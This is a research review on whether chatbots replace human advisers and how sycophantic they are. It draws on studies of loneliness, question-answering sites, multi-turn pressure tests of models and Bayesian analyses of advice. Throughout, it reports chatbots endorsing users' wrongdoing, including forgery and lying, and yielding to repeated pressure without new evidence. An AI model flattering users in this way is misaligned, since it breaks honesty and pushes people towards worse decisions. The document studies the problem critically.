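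In Li's experiment, students who texted a randomly chosen classmate every day were less lonely after two weeks, while those who texted a chatbot named Sam were no less lonely than those who kept a journal. Sam expressed more empathy than the classmates did. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Li suggests that people also need the chance to give support. The students offered far more support to each other than to Sam.

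This result suggests what someone might miss if a chatbot replaced a new acquaintance, but it doesn't show whether chatbots do replace acquaintances. The students who talked to Sam were free to see as many classmates as they liked. The classmates also had advantages unrelated to their messages. Petrova notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026) that each pair had briefly met in the laboratory first, and that a third of the students swapped contact details at the end. Few of the students were very lonely to begin with, so the chatbot had little room to reduce their loneliness.

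In a seven-day study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that people felt less lonely after each session with a chatbot than before it. They were also significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days, although the control group became less lonely too. This is compatible with Li's finding, because De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt straight after talking to the chatbot. Li's students also reported a better mood at that point, but they were no less lonely two weeks later.

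### Questions that used to go to strangers

None of these experiments recorded what people asked each other. Websites where strangers answer questions do, and their records go back many years. Those records are the closest thing to a count of the questions people used to ask other people.

The first sign of a change came from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions about code. Weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, compared the site with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and with mathematics sites, and estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting by 15.6%. They raised the estimate to 25% in the published version. Posting was already declining, but they calculated that it fell more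 in those six months than it would have in five years at the earlier rate.

Later research suggests that the people who stopped asking were mostly newcomers. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), experienced members with ties to the community stayed active, and the questions that remained were harder. If people with ties are generally slower to leave, the employee will probably stop posting to strangers long before she stops ringing her sister. But new members normally form ties by asking easy questions, so those who never ask miss the chance to form them.

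Code is also a special case because a programmer can run a chatbot's answer to check whether it is right. This test serves the same purpose as Festinger's hammer, so the programmer loses little by not asking anyone else, unlike the employee with a question about her manager.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, studied 26 communities on the discussion site Reddit where people ask for legal, medical, financial or technical advice. They compared the number of posts with that in 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants, where people mostly share projects and a chatbot is less of a substitute. From the months before ChatGPT's release to the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The margin of error allows for a relative fall of up to 3.4%.

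If chatbots were writing some of the posts, the number of posts could stay steady while people wrote fewer of them. Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts through software that estimates how likely a text is to be machine-written. The share of AI-written posts rose by two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. It would have had to rise by 5.1 points to hide the smallest fall anyone had reported for Reddit.

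That earlier figure came from Gao and Hahn, who found a fall of about 8% in 17 Reddit advice communities compared with a year earlier. Ibrahim and Zaki think such results may reflect trends that had nothing to do with AI. They repeated their analysis 66 times, each time pretending that ChatGPT had come out on some earlier date. They often found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community had already been growing or shrinking at different rates. In their own results, communities for idle curiosity, where people ask for simple explanations or try to identify odd objects, lost 18.3% of their posts after ChatGPT appeared, but these communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year.

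This is a good reason to distrust the smaller estimates, but it doesn't explain the abrupt fall on Stack Overflow. Most likely, chatbots quickly replaced strangers for routine programming questions but had no comparable effect on Reddit's advice communities in the period Ibrahim and Zaki mainly studied. That period ended in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots than do now. They also examined 2024 and 2025, but by then Google had signed a deal with Reddit and begun showing AI answers in its search results, which makes the cause of any change harder to identify.

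The most relevant Reddit communities are ones like r/relationship_advice, where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Some researchers expect people to keep posting there because they want a reply from a person. Others expect personal questions to decline first, because a chatbot is easier to confide in. Ibrahim and Zaki could not determine which view is right, because posting in personal and practical communities had been diverging for years before ChatGPT and they found no reliable way to adjust for this.

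### Classmates and colleagues

Workplaces resemble the employee's situation more than websites do, because people who ask a colleague for help will usually see that colleague again. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 248 knowledge workers read descriptions of tasks done with or without AI, then said how willing they would be to ask a colleague for help afterwards. They were less willing when the task had involved AI, especially if the task was brainstorming. The effect was weaker for managers.

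Brainstorming is the task that matters most here, because a colleague who hears a half-formed plan can also say that it won't work. Finding a file or correcting a spelling mistake is a service the worker may need only once.

Chow and colleagues explain the result partly by the drawbacks of asking a colleague for help. A worker who asks admits that she can't solve the problem alone and may feel that she owes something in return. Using a chatbot avoids both. They also cite a survey by Yu and colleagues of service employees in China, in which those who worked more with AI asked for less help, apparently because they felt they already had what they needed. The survey can't show whether they were right. Its finding fits the displacement view's assumption that people stop seeking a second opinion once they no longer feel unsure.

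Chow and colleagues mention two studies suggesting that students with access to generative AI also go on to ask classmates or teachers for less help.

These results point more clearly towards displacement than the experiments on loneliness do, but the workplace study measured only what people said they would do in imagined situations. People who say they would be less willing to ask a colleague may still ask one in practice. Fewer questions might also be welcome in some offices, where staff spend much of the day interrupting each other. The loss may be avoidable, since participants were more willing to ask for help when the AI was in a shared workspace and their colleagues could see how they used it. Colleagues who can see the question can more easily comment on the answer.

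### Why loneliness and hours are poor measures

Most of the best-designed studies measured loneliness or time with others, and neither is a good measure of reality-testing. People can talk for as long as before without asking each other about anything still undecided, as in the sisters' Wednesday call. Or the employee might see her sister half as often and still phone her for ten minutes before every important decision.

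Zhang and colleagues asked only about time people spent with others in person, so their measure would include an afternoon of small talk with coworkers but not a long phone call with a sister.

People may feel less lonely when they get worse advice, because they feel connected when they think others see things as they do, and a useful adviser sometimes has to disagree. If a chatbot agrees that her manager is a bully, an employee may feel understood and score lower on a loneliness questionnaire that week. She may score higher if a colleague tells her that she started the quarrel. Members of an echo chamber may likewise have plenty of friends and feel close to all of them, even though they seldom hear disagreement.

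For the same reason, evidence that chatbots made people lonelier would not prove that those people had lost a check on their beliefs. Li's students became less lonely by texting a classmate, but nobody knows whether they asked that classmate about anything important.

### An experiment on questions instead of hours

A better experiment would track specific decisions. Researchers could recruit people who already discuss personal matters with a chatbot and ask each of them to name a decision they expect to make in the next three months, and to say which way they are leaning, how sure they are and whom they would normally consult. They would then ask a random half to stop taking personal questions to chatbots, while the rest carried on as usual. Both groups could still use chatbots for other tasks such as spreadsheets and recipes.

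Asking chatbot users to stop is more practical than giving chatbots to people who don't use them. Keeping a comparison group away from chatbots today would be even harder than keeping one off the internet was for Kraut and Kiesler's team in the 1990s.

Every two weeks, everyone would answer the same questions about the decision:

- Have you made up your mind?
- Whom did you discuss it with before you did?
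- Did anyone disagree with you or tell you something you didn't know?
- Did this change what you decided, or how sure you were?

The main result would be the share of decisions that people discussed with someone else before deciding. If this share were lower among those who kept using chatbots, the best explanation would be that chatbots displace conversations with people. If those who stopped using chatbots decided alone or searched online instead, the chatbots had not been replacing anyone. If those who kept using chatbots consulted others more, that would be the first direct experimental support for the view that chatbots complement such conversations. With about 390 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%.

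Researchers should also question the people participants say they consulted, if the participants agree. An employee may honestly report that she discussed resigning with her sister, but her sister may remember only being told about it.

The experiment would also have weaknesses. Regularly asking participants whom they have consulted might remind both groups to consult someone, so it would be sensible to question some participants only at the end. People most attached to their chatbots would be least likely to agree to stop using them. The researchers should not ask people to stop if a chatbot is their only source of support, so the results would not apply to them. Three months may also be too short to undo an old habit. If the employee has not asked her sister's opinion for two years, she may not start again just because she has stopped using the chatbot, and the experiment would then underestimate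 how much advice the chatbot had replaced.

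## Whether a chatbot disagrees as an independent person would

Chatbots can check a person's ideas better than friends and family only if they object when an independent person would. They could fail by agreeing too readily, or by objecting often but making the same mistakes as the user or each other. Researchers have measured the first problem much more thoroughly than the second.

### How Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots with people

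The most detailed comparison is the first study in the *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, which measured how often chatbots endorse what a user has done or plans to do. Between March and August 2025, they tested 11 models. Four were the companies' own products: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Anyone can download the other seven, which came from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers gave them three kinds of text:

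- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with an answer from a person.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
- 6,560 sentences in which people mention something potentially harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

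For the requests and the sentences, GPT-4o sorted the replies into four groups. A reply could explicitly endorse the action, explicitly decline to endorse it, endorse it implicitly by simply helping, or be neutral. The researchers then calculated the endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = explicit endorsements ÷ (explicit endorsements + explicit objections)

They left out the other two groups because human raters could not reliably tell them apart. Two students who checked a sample agreed on 84% of the explicit replies, but on only 49% when they had to use all four labels.

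On the requests for advice, humans endorsed 39% of actions and the models endorsed about 87% on average. The paper calls this 48% higher, but the gap is 48 percentage points, so the models' rate was more than double the human rate. The widely quoted figure of 49%, which according to Stanford University combines the advice requests with the Reddit posts, has the same problem. Taken literally, "49% more often" than a human rate of 39% would mean that the models endorsed about 58% of actions.

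### How rarely the models objected

The endorsement rate describes only replies that took a clear position, and most did not. An earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues gives the number of replies in each group, which makes it possible to work out shares of all the replies to requests for advice:

| | Answers from people | Answers from the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorsed the action | 12% | 25% |
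| Explicitly objected to it | 19% | 3% |
| Did neither | 68% | 72% |

The difference in objections matters most for reality-testing. Human respondents objected to what the person had done or planned in about 20% of their answers, while the models did so in about 3%. Gemini objected the most of any model, in 7% of its answers.

The many replies that did neither also matter. If the employee asks for help wording her resignation letter and the chatbot writes a good one, its reply belongs in this group, but her sister would probably ask why she was resigning. When Cheng and colleagues tried out neutral replies for their later experiments, people often took them as approval.

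Endorsement can also be hard to recognize, because the models rarely wrote that users were "right". One user asked whether it was wrong that he had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. According to Stanford University, the model called his behavior unconventional but said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

### The Reddit posts and the harmful actions

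On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average, compared with 0% for people. The human rate is zero because the researchers kept only posts where the forum's verdict, taken from the top-voted comment, went against the writer. Plenty of other readers may have disagreed with that verdict.

The researchers told the models to answer these posts with only a verdict. When they allowed full replies and scored them the same way as the advice, the average rose to 56%, so the verdict-only format doesn't explain the result.

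Random verdicts would also have cleared about half of these writers. To tell whether a model is biased towards users or merely bad at judging quarrels, we also need to know how often it clears people who did nothing wrong. Assume that half of all writers are in the wrong and that a chatbot clears 90% of those in the right. If it clears 51% of those in the wrong, a writer it clears has a 64% chance of being in the right, up from 50%, and a writer it blames has an 83% chance of being in the wrong. On these assumptions, the employee should take a chatbot's objection much more seriously than its support.

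The models behind this average differ widely. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* (2026) reports that Gemini cleared 18% of the writers and Qwen 79%. Under the same assumptions, a writer's chance of being in the right would rise to 83% if Gemini cleared them, but only to 53% if Qwen did.

The models' endorsement rate for the harmful actions was 47%, but this again excludes replies that took no clear position, which made up more than three-quarters of the total. The models explicitly endorsed about 10% of all the statements. Cheng and colleagues took these statements from longer posts, so the models saw each confession without its context. This part of the study shows that models sometimes approve of forgery and lying, but it had no human answers for comparison, so it doesn't show that people would have approved less often.

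### Strangers are not friends

The human answers in the advice comparison came from strangers, not the askers' friends. Nearly all were highly rated Reddit comments, and 39 came from professional advice columnists. Someone who answers a stranger on Reddit risks little by being blunt, and voters may reward bluntness.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) questioned the paper's method, arguing that top-rated comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied that they had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be a neutral outsider. They had obtained similar results with paid online workers as judges. But they agreed that people close to the asker might answer differently,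 and said it was an open question whether this would widen or narrow the gap.

Friendship might well narrow the gap between strangers and chatbots, since people are reluctant to pass on bad news. But friends would have to object only about a sixth as often as the strangers did to do no better than the models. Some friends probably do object that rarely, at least to the asker's face.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compares AI with people who gave advice in a conversation instead of posting a comment. Participants rated the AI's advice as more sycophantic than the human advice, by 5.68 to 4.81, a moderately large difference of 0.63 standard deviations. This suggests that users can notice flattery, at least when researchers ask them about it. But the ratings measure how flattering the advice seemed, not whether either adviser objected when it should have.

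None of these studies asked the user's own friends. A better study would have people describe a current quarrel in writing, then send the same description to a chatbot, a stranger and two friends they would normally consult. The friends would have to reply directly to the person who wrote to them, because they might be franker with a researcher. Independent judges who had also heard from the other person in the quarrel could then decide which objections were justified.

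### Models released in 2026

Companies have since replaced most of the models in Cheng and colleagues' study. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the widest check on whether newer models are different. They sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including models in use in September 2026. Each message described a decision, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to another person, and which way the user was leaning. The researchers counted the points for and against that leaning in each model's first reply.

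Every model gave more points for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend since 2024. The slant was moderate. In full conversations with the two models studied most closely, about 62% of the points supported the user's leaning and the rest opposed it. These decisions involved much less pride than a quarrel does. People may be happy to hear arguments against buying shares but unwilling to hear that they were rude.

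In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the employee's conversation. They had a program play users who wanted a particular answer and kept pressing for it over five messages. Another program checked whether the chatbot gave in, flattered the user or treated weak evidence as proof. Suppose the chatbot tells the employee that one quarrel doesn't show that her manager wants her gone. The chatbot should be sympathetic but keep its answer if she replies that she needs someone on her side, and change its answer if she produces an email in which the manager asks for her to be replaced.

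The eight models in the study failed in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy:

| Model | Conversations with a sycophantic reply |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% |

The other three were GPT-5.6-Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.1. The most common failure was giving in to pressure without new evidence. Failures were most frequent in conversations about family, friends and social life. About 94% of the failures that the judging program cited came after the first reply, so a test that stops there, like Conlon and Schwardmann's count, would miss most of them.

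These percentages can't be used to estimate how often chatbots give in during everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues made the conversations difficult on purpose. They wrote two versions of each conversation, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one of them, they kept that version. This also made DeepSeek's own score worse. A single bad reply made a whole conversation count as a failure. The study also had no human comparison, and many friends would give in too after being asked five times to take someone's side.

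The models did change their answers when the user had good evidence. The judging program found no case in which one wrongly refused to.

Today's chatbots can disagree far more than they usually do if instructed to, but most people use them without such instructions. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6-Astra's failure rate fell from 27% to 3% and Gemini's from 64% to 7%. But most of the models then became worse at acknowledging what users had said about their feelings. Gemini failed to do this in 42% of the conversations designed to test it, up from 5%. A longer instruction that also asked for warmth cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models they tried, without making the models worse at acknowledging feelings.

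Neither study repeated Cheng and colleagues' test on the new models, so we can't say whether the gap between chatbots and human strangers has narrowed. Both show that the tendency to side with users was still widespread in the autumn of 2026.

### How many advisers a chatbot is worth

A chatbot that objected as often as a stranger could still be a poor second opinion if it tended to make the same mistakes as the user's other advisers. In 1985, the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how much this tendency to make the same mistakes reduces the value of asking several people.

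Suppose the employee asks several advisers how many months she would need to find another job, and averages their answers. Each is about equally accurate, and none is consistently too hopeful or too gloomy. Let n be the number of advisers and r the correlation between any two advisers' errors. If r is 0, one adviser's error gives no clue to another's. If r is 1, they all make the same error. The average is then as accurate as the average of this many fully independent advisers:

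effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula follows from how errors cancel out. Let V be the variance of one adviser's error, or the average squared error. If n advisers are independent, some guess too high while others guess too low, and the variance of their average is V/n. If their errors have a positive correlation r, less of the error cancels, and the variance is V × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent advisers who would give the same variance.

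If four friends' errors have a correlation of 0.2, they count as 4/1.6, or 2.5 advisers. If the employee asks one chatbot four times and the correlation is 0.9, the four answers count as 4/3.7, or about 1.1 advisers. These correlations are illustrative, and nobody should read them as measurements of real friends or chatbots. The table shows how much depends on them:

| Correlation of errors (r) | Four advisers count as | The most that any number of advisers can count as |
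|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.9, asking a hundred times is hardly better than asking once. The answers may be worded differently and raise different points, so the employee could easily feel she had considered every side.

Friends don't always belong in the second row. If the employee tells her sister and her old friend the same misleading story, both may be wrong for the same reason, so their errors could be highly correlated. The correlation would be even higher if each of them typed her story into ChatGPT before calling back. The colleague's errors are less correlated with theirs because she saw the quarrel herself.

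The employee can also count herself as an adviser. If her errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the chatbot's, the two together count as 1.05 advisers, so consulting it adds almost nothing. She and the colleague count as 1.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The chatbot would do much better on a question such as how long her notice period is likely to be, because its answer would depend less on what she told it.

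The formula leaves out errors that always go in the same direction. If every adviser is too kind to the employee, averaging their opinions gives her a precise estimate that is still too kind. Sycophancy is this kind of error, so consulting more sycophantic advisers doesn't remove it, even if they are otherwise independent.

### Asking a different chatbot

Someone who doubts ChatGPT's answer might ask Claude or Gemini the same question. How much this helps depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. Because these test questions have correct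 answers and most quarrels don't, the 60% figure can't be used in the formula as the correlation for personal advice.

The Reddit results allow a rough check on a question closer to the employee's. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek cleared 76% of the writers whom the forum had blamed, and Qwen 79%. Since these add up to 155%, both models must have cleared the same writer in at least 55% of cases. Someone in the wrong who consulted both would therefore have had a better than even chance of being told by both that she wasn't. But Gemini cleared only 18%, so it must have disagreed with Qwen in at least 61% of cases. A second chatbot can be a real check if it is stricter than the first, but a user who doesn't know which one is stricter may believe the one she likes better.

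Even models that give different answers may share a bias towards the user. All 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison leaned towards what the user already wanted to do. A user who consults several models might find new arguments, but most of the arguments would probably still support her side.

### Hearing one side of a quarrel

A chatbot usually gets only one side of a quarrel, as does a friend who wasn't there. In *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence* (1996), the psychologists Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky gave people the facts of legal disputes, along with the arguments of one side or both, and asked them to predict how a jury would decide. Those who had heard only one side leaned towards it, although they knew they were missing the other side's case. They were generally less accurate than those who had heard both sides, but more confident, since a story is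 easier to believe when it is consistent.

So an adviser who hears only the employee's side should be less sure than the story makes her feel. Chatbots seem to do badly at this. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested them with *ELEPHANT*, a set of tests for social sycophancy. Some of its tests pair a Reddit post about a moral conflict with a version told from the other person's point of view, as Wang (2026) explains in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*. A model that judged only the conflict would blame the same person both times, but in about half of the conflicts, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong.

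If a chatbot would have supported whoever was typing, the employee can't use its support to judge who was right. Her manager could describe an employee who keeps missing deadlines and hear from the same chatbot that she had been patient. Both would then return to work with an apparently neutral opinion in their favour.

Chatbots may be getting better at disagreeing with users. In a five-week course project, Wang found that DeepSeek R1, a model that works through a problem before answering, sided with the narrator less often. But R1 dates from January 2025, and Pulipaka and colleagues found that much newer models still often sided with users.

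Being given only one side of a story can't fully explain why chatbots agree so often, because people on Reddit also had only the writer's account and objected far more often. Some may have noticed what a story left out or considered how the other person would have told it. A chatbot could do this with the same text, though the deliberately sycophantic one in a later experiment by Cheng and colleagues mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies.

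The employee can partly avoid the problem by describing the quarrel as if she were the manager, or without saying which person she is. If the chatbot's verdict changes when she does this, she knows not to rely on it. But she still has to write the manager's side herself, and can include only what she knows.

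## How agreement and disagreement from a chatbot change beliefs

A chatbot that agrees with nearly everyone can mislead a user who gives its agreement as much weight as a friend's, but a user who knows about this tendency can allow for it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how large a mistake it can be to treat the two as equal.

### What an agreement is worth

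Suppose the employee thinks there is a 50% chance that her manager treated her unfairly. She asks a friend who agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong, and the friend agrees. To find her new belief, she divides the chance that she is right and the friend agrees by the total chance that the friend agrees:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 73%

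If she asks a chatbot that agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 85% of the time when she is wrong, the same calculation gives 0.45 / 0.875, or 51%. She learns almost nothing from its agreement, because it would probably have agreed even if she were wrong.

Several agreements in a row are easier to combine using odds. She starts at even odds, and each agreement multiplies them by the ratio of the two rates, which is 80/30 (2.67) for the friend and 90/85 (1.06) for the chatbot. Five agreements bring the odds to 135 to 1 if they come from advisers like the friend, but only 1.33 to 1 if they come from the chatbot.

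| | Friend | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when she is right | 80% | 90% |
| Agrees when she is wrong | 30% | 85% |
| Her belief after one agreement | 73% | 51% |
| Her belief after one objection | 22% | 40% |
| Her belief after five agreements | 99% | 57% |

If the employee treats the chatbot's agreement as being as informative as a friend's, she will be 99% sure she is right after five agreements, when only 57% is justified. Even 57% is too high, because the calculation treats the agreements as independent, and five answers from one chatbot about one quarrel are hardly independent. If they were, an employee who is wrong would have a 44% chance of hearing the chatbot agree all five times, compared with about a 1 in 400 chance of hearing five friends all agree.

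These rates are invented, and a real user would have trouble learning the true ones because she may never find out who was right about the quarrel. Judging a weather forecaster is easier, since the user can compare the forecasts with the actual weather.

### Examples that fit the guess

A chatbot can also mislead through the evidence it supplies. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) works out how this would affect a perfectly rational user who doesn't know that the chatbot is choosing evidence to suit her.

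A user tells the chatbot her hypothesis, h\*, and it replies with some evidence, d. Under Bayes' rule, she should weight each possible hypothesis h by p(d | h), the probability of seeing that evidence if h were true. If the chatbot draws its evidence fairly from the world, enough of it will lead her to the truth, provided the truth is among the hypotheses she is considering. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its evidence from p(d | h\*), the distribution she would expect if her hypothesis were true. She grows surer of h\* with each reply, whether or not h\* is correct.

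Batista and Griffiths also prove that a population of such users learns nothing from a reply. If the number of people who start with each hypothesis is proportional to its plausibility, the average belief in every hypothesis stays the same, but each person becomes surer of their first guess. This doesn't require wishful thinking, and United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another model in which an ideally rational user is vulnerable to "delusional spiraling".

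Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people with a puzzle adapted from one that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. All three numbers had to be even, but people can easily guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied each new sequence.

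Suppose someone thinks the narrow rule and the true rule are equally likely, and that one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two. If 8-10-12 comes up by chance, she should become 91% sure of the narrow rule. If the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fits her guess, she would have seen such a sequence under either rule, so she should stay at 50%.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
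|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However it liked, with no instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. In a fifth group, where the chatbot was told to make people feel intelligent and correct, 11.8% found the rule. About twice as many people found the rule when they saw random sequences as when they saw sequences chosen to contradict their guesses, which suggests that a fair sample of the evidence is more useful than evidence chosen to prove people wrong.

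More people dropped out of the random group than the other groups before giving a final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming sequences), but too few to explain a difference of more than 60 points in confidence. A bigger limitation is that participants could not propose their own sequences, as Wason's participants could. The employee, by contrast, can ask her chatbot what would count against her view of the manager. Batista and Griffiths also acknowledge that a number puzzle is abstract and has low stakes, so people might respond differently when discussing something they care about.

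### Agreement about a real quarrel

Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In Studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit, where other users had blamed the writer in every case. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. In Study 3, people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it live with an agreeable or a critical chatbot for eight rounds.

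| | People | Belief in being right, compared with the critical reply | Willingness to make amends, compared with the critical reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2a, imagined conflict | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Study 2b, imagined conflict | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Study 3, own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, the two groups differed by about one point on a seven-point scale in how right they thought they were, and by about half a point in how willing they were to make amends. The effects may have been smaller there because people had already thought about their own quarrels and knew things that the chatbot didn't. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of the people the chatbot criticised apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those it supported.

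The percentages compare an agreeable chatbot with a critical one. The experiments had no group that received a neutral reply or no reply, so they can't show whether agreement made people surer or criticism made them less sure. Conlon and Schwardmann raise this objection. If the difference came mostly from criticism, the agreeable chatbot may have barely changed people's beliefs. Someone who consulted it instead of a frank friend would still miss the friend's criticism, but that is a different harm from being pushed further into error.

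In Study 2b, Cheng and colleagues told some people that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although AI had written all the replies. People rated the replies labelled as human as better and more trustworthy, but the label made no significant difference to how far they thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The replies labelled as AI still influenced people, even though they trusted them less. An experiment of this size could have missed a modest effect of the label, and participants saw only one reply, so they had no chance to notice that the adviser agreed with everybody.

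People seem to see an agreeable chatbot as fair. Participants often described it as "objective" or "honest", and in Study 2b, the more objective they thought their adviser was, the more strongly its support affected them. In the studies that asked, participants were 13% more willing to return to the agreeable version with similar questions. In tables from an earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, the only personal trait that clearly changed the size of the effect was a favourable attitude to AI, which made people more likely to believe the chatbot when it said they were right.

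### One-sided facts and flattery

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) included a neutral group in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the study's three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o, and three of the four groups discussed gun control. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm one group's views and question another's, and gave it no instructions for the third. The fourth group discussed cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

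People who talked to the affirming chatbot came away with more extreme views and felt surer of them, while those who talked to the questioning chatbot became less extreme and less sure. People who talked to the affirming chatbot were also more likely to think they were above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

The third group's result is the most relevant to everyday use, because few people tell a chatbot to affirm or question their politics. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. This may be because a chatbot without special instructions writes less about gun control than the affirming one did, or because people had already heard most of the arguments.

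In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and flattery separately. Some chatbots supported or challenged people with facts, while others simply validated or disagreed with them. One-sided facts did the most to make views more extreme and certain, while validation did the most to make the conversation enjoyable. Two other experiments had similar results. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates, and reports that slanted information in the search results had a strong effect and a sycophantic tone had a smaller one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of arguments on the user's side was a better predictor than flattery of how a conversation affected choices.

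This is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect users by making chatbots less gushing. The employee could easily learn to ignore "what a thoughtful question", but she would find it much harder to notice that a neutral-sounding list of six signs of a hostile manager leaves out the innocent explanations.

### Asking narrow questions

Users also shape the evidence they see through the questions they ask. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) was an early test of whether people search more one-sidedly with a chatbot than with a search page. The researchers asked 115 Americans to research a controversial question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. One group used an ordinary search page, another used a chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third used the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the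 same balanced set of 47 documents.

For each person, Sharma and colleagues subtracted the share of queries that opposed the person's existing view from the share that supported it. The difference averaged about 1 percentage point with ordinary search and 15 or 16 with the chatbots. Chatbot users tended to write longer, more opinionated queries, perhaps because they treated the search as a conversation. But their attitudes did not change significantly, and their essays were no more one-sided. The only sign that their views had hardened came afterwards, when they read two new articles and favoured the one on their own side more strongly than the ordinary searchers did.

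In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot slanted towards their existing view. The lean in their queries rose to 43 points, and their attitudes moved slightly further in the direction they already favoured, though the difference from the neutral chatbot fell just short of statistical significance. A chatbot slanted against people's views made their essays more balanced but had little effect on what they searched for or believed. On average, people rated the opposing chatbot as biased, but they could not reliably tell the supportive one from the neutral one.

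Later research suggests that narrow questions are a problem well beyond chatbots. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. People who thought caffeine was healthy were more likely to look up its benefits, and those who expected crime to rise tended to use search terms that matched that expectation. In the studies that asked about motives, only about 5% to 11% of people said they had chosen their words to confirm a belief.

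Leung and Urminsky then assigned people opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". After reading ChatGPT's answers, the two groups were half a standard deviation apart in their beliefs, even though each answer mentioned the other side. With Google, the gap was 1.39 standard deviations. The two tools had nearly the same effect on beliefs about petrol prices, while ChatGPT had the larger effect on beliefs about crime. These comparisons involve different groups of people, but they don't suggest that chatbots consistently affect beliefs more than search engines do.

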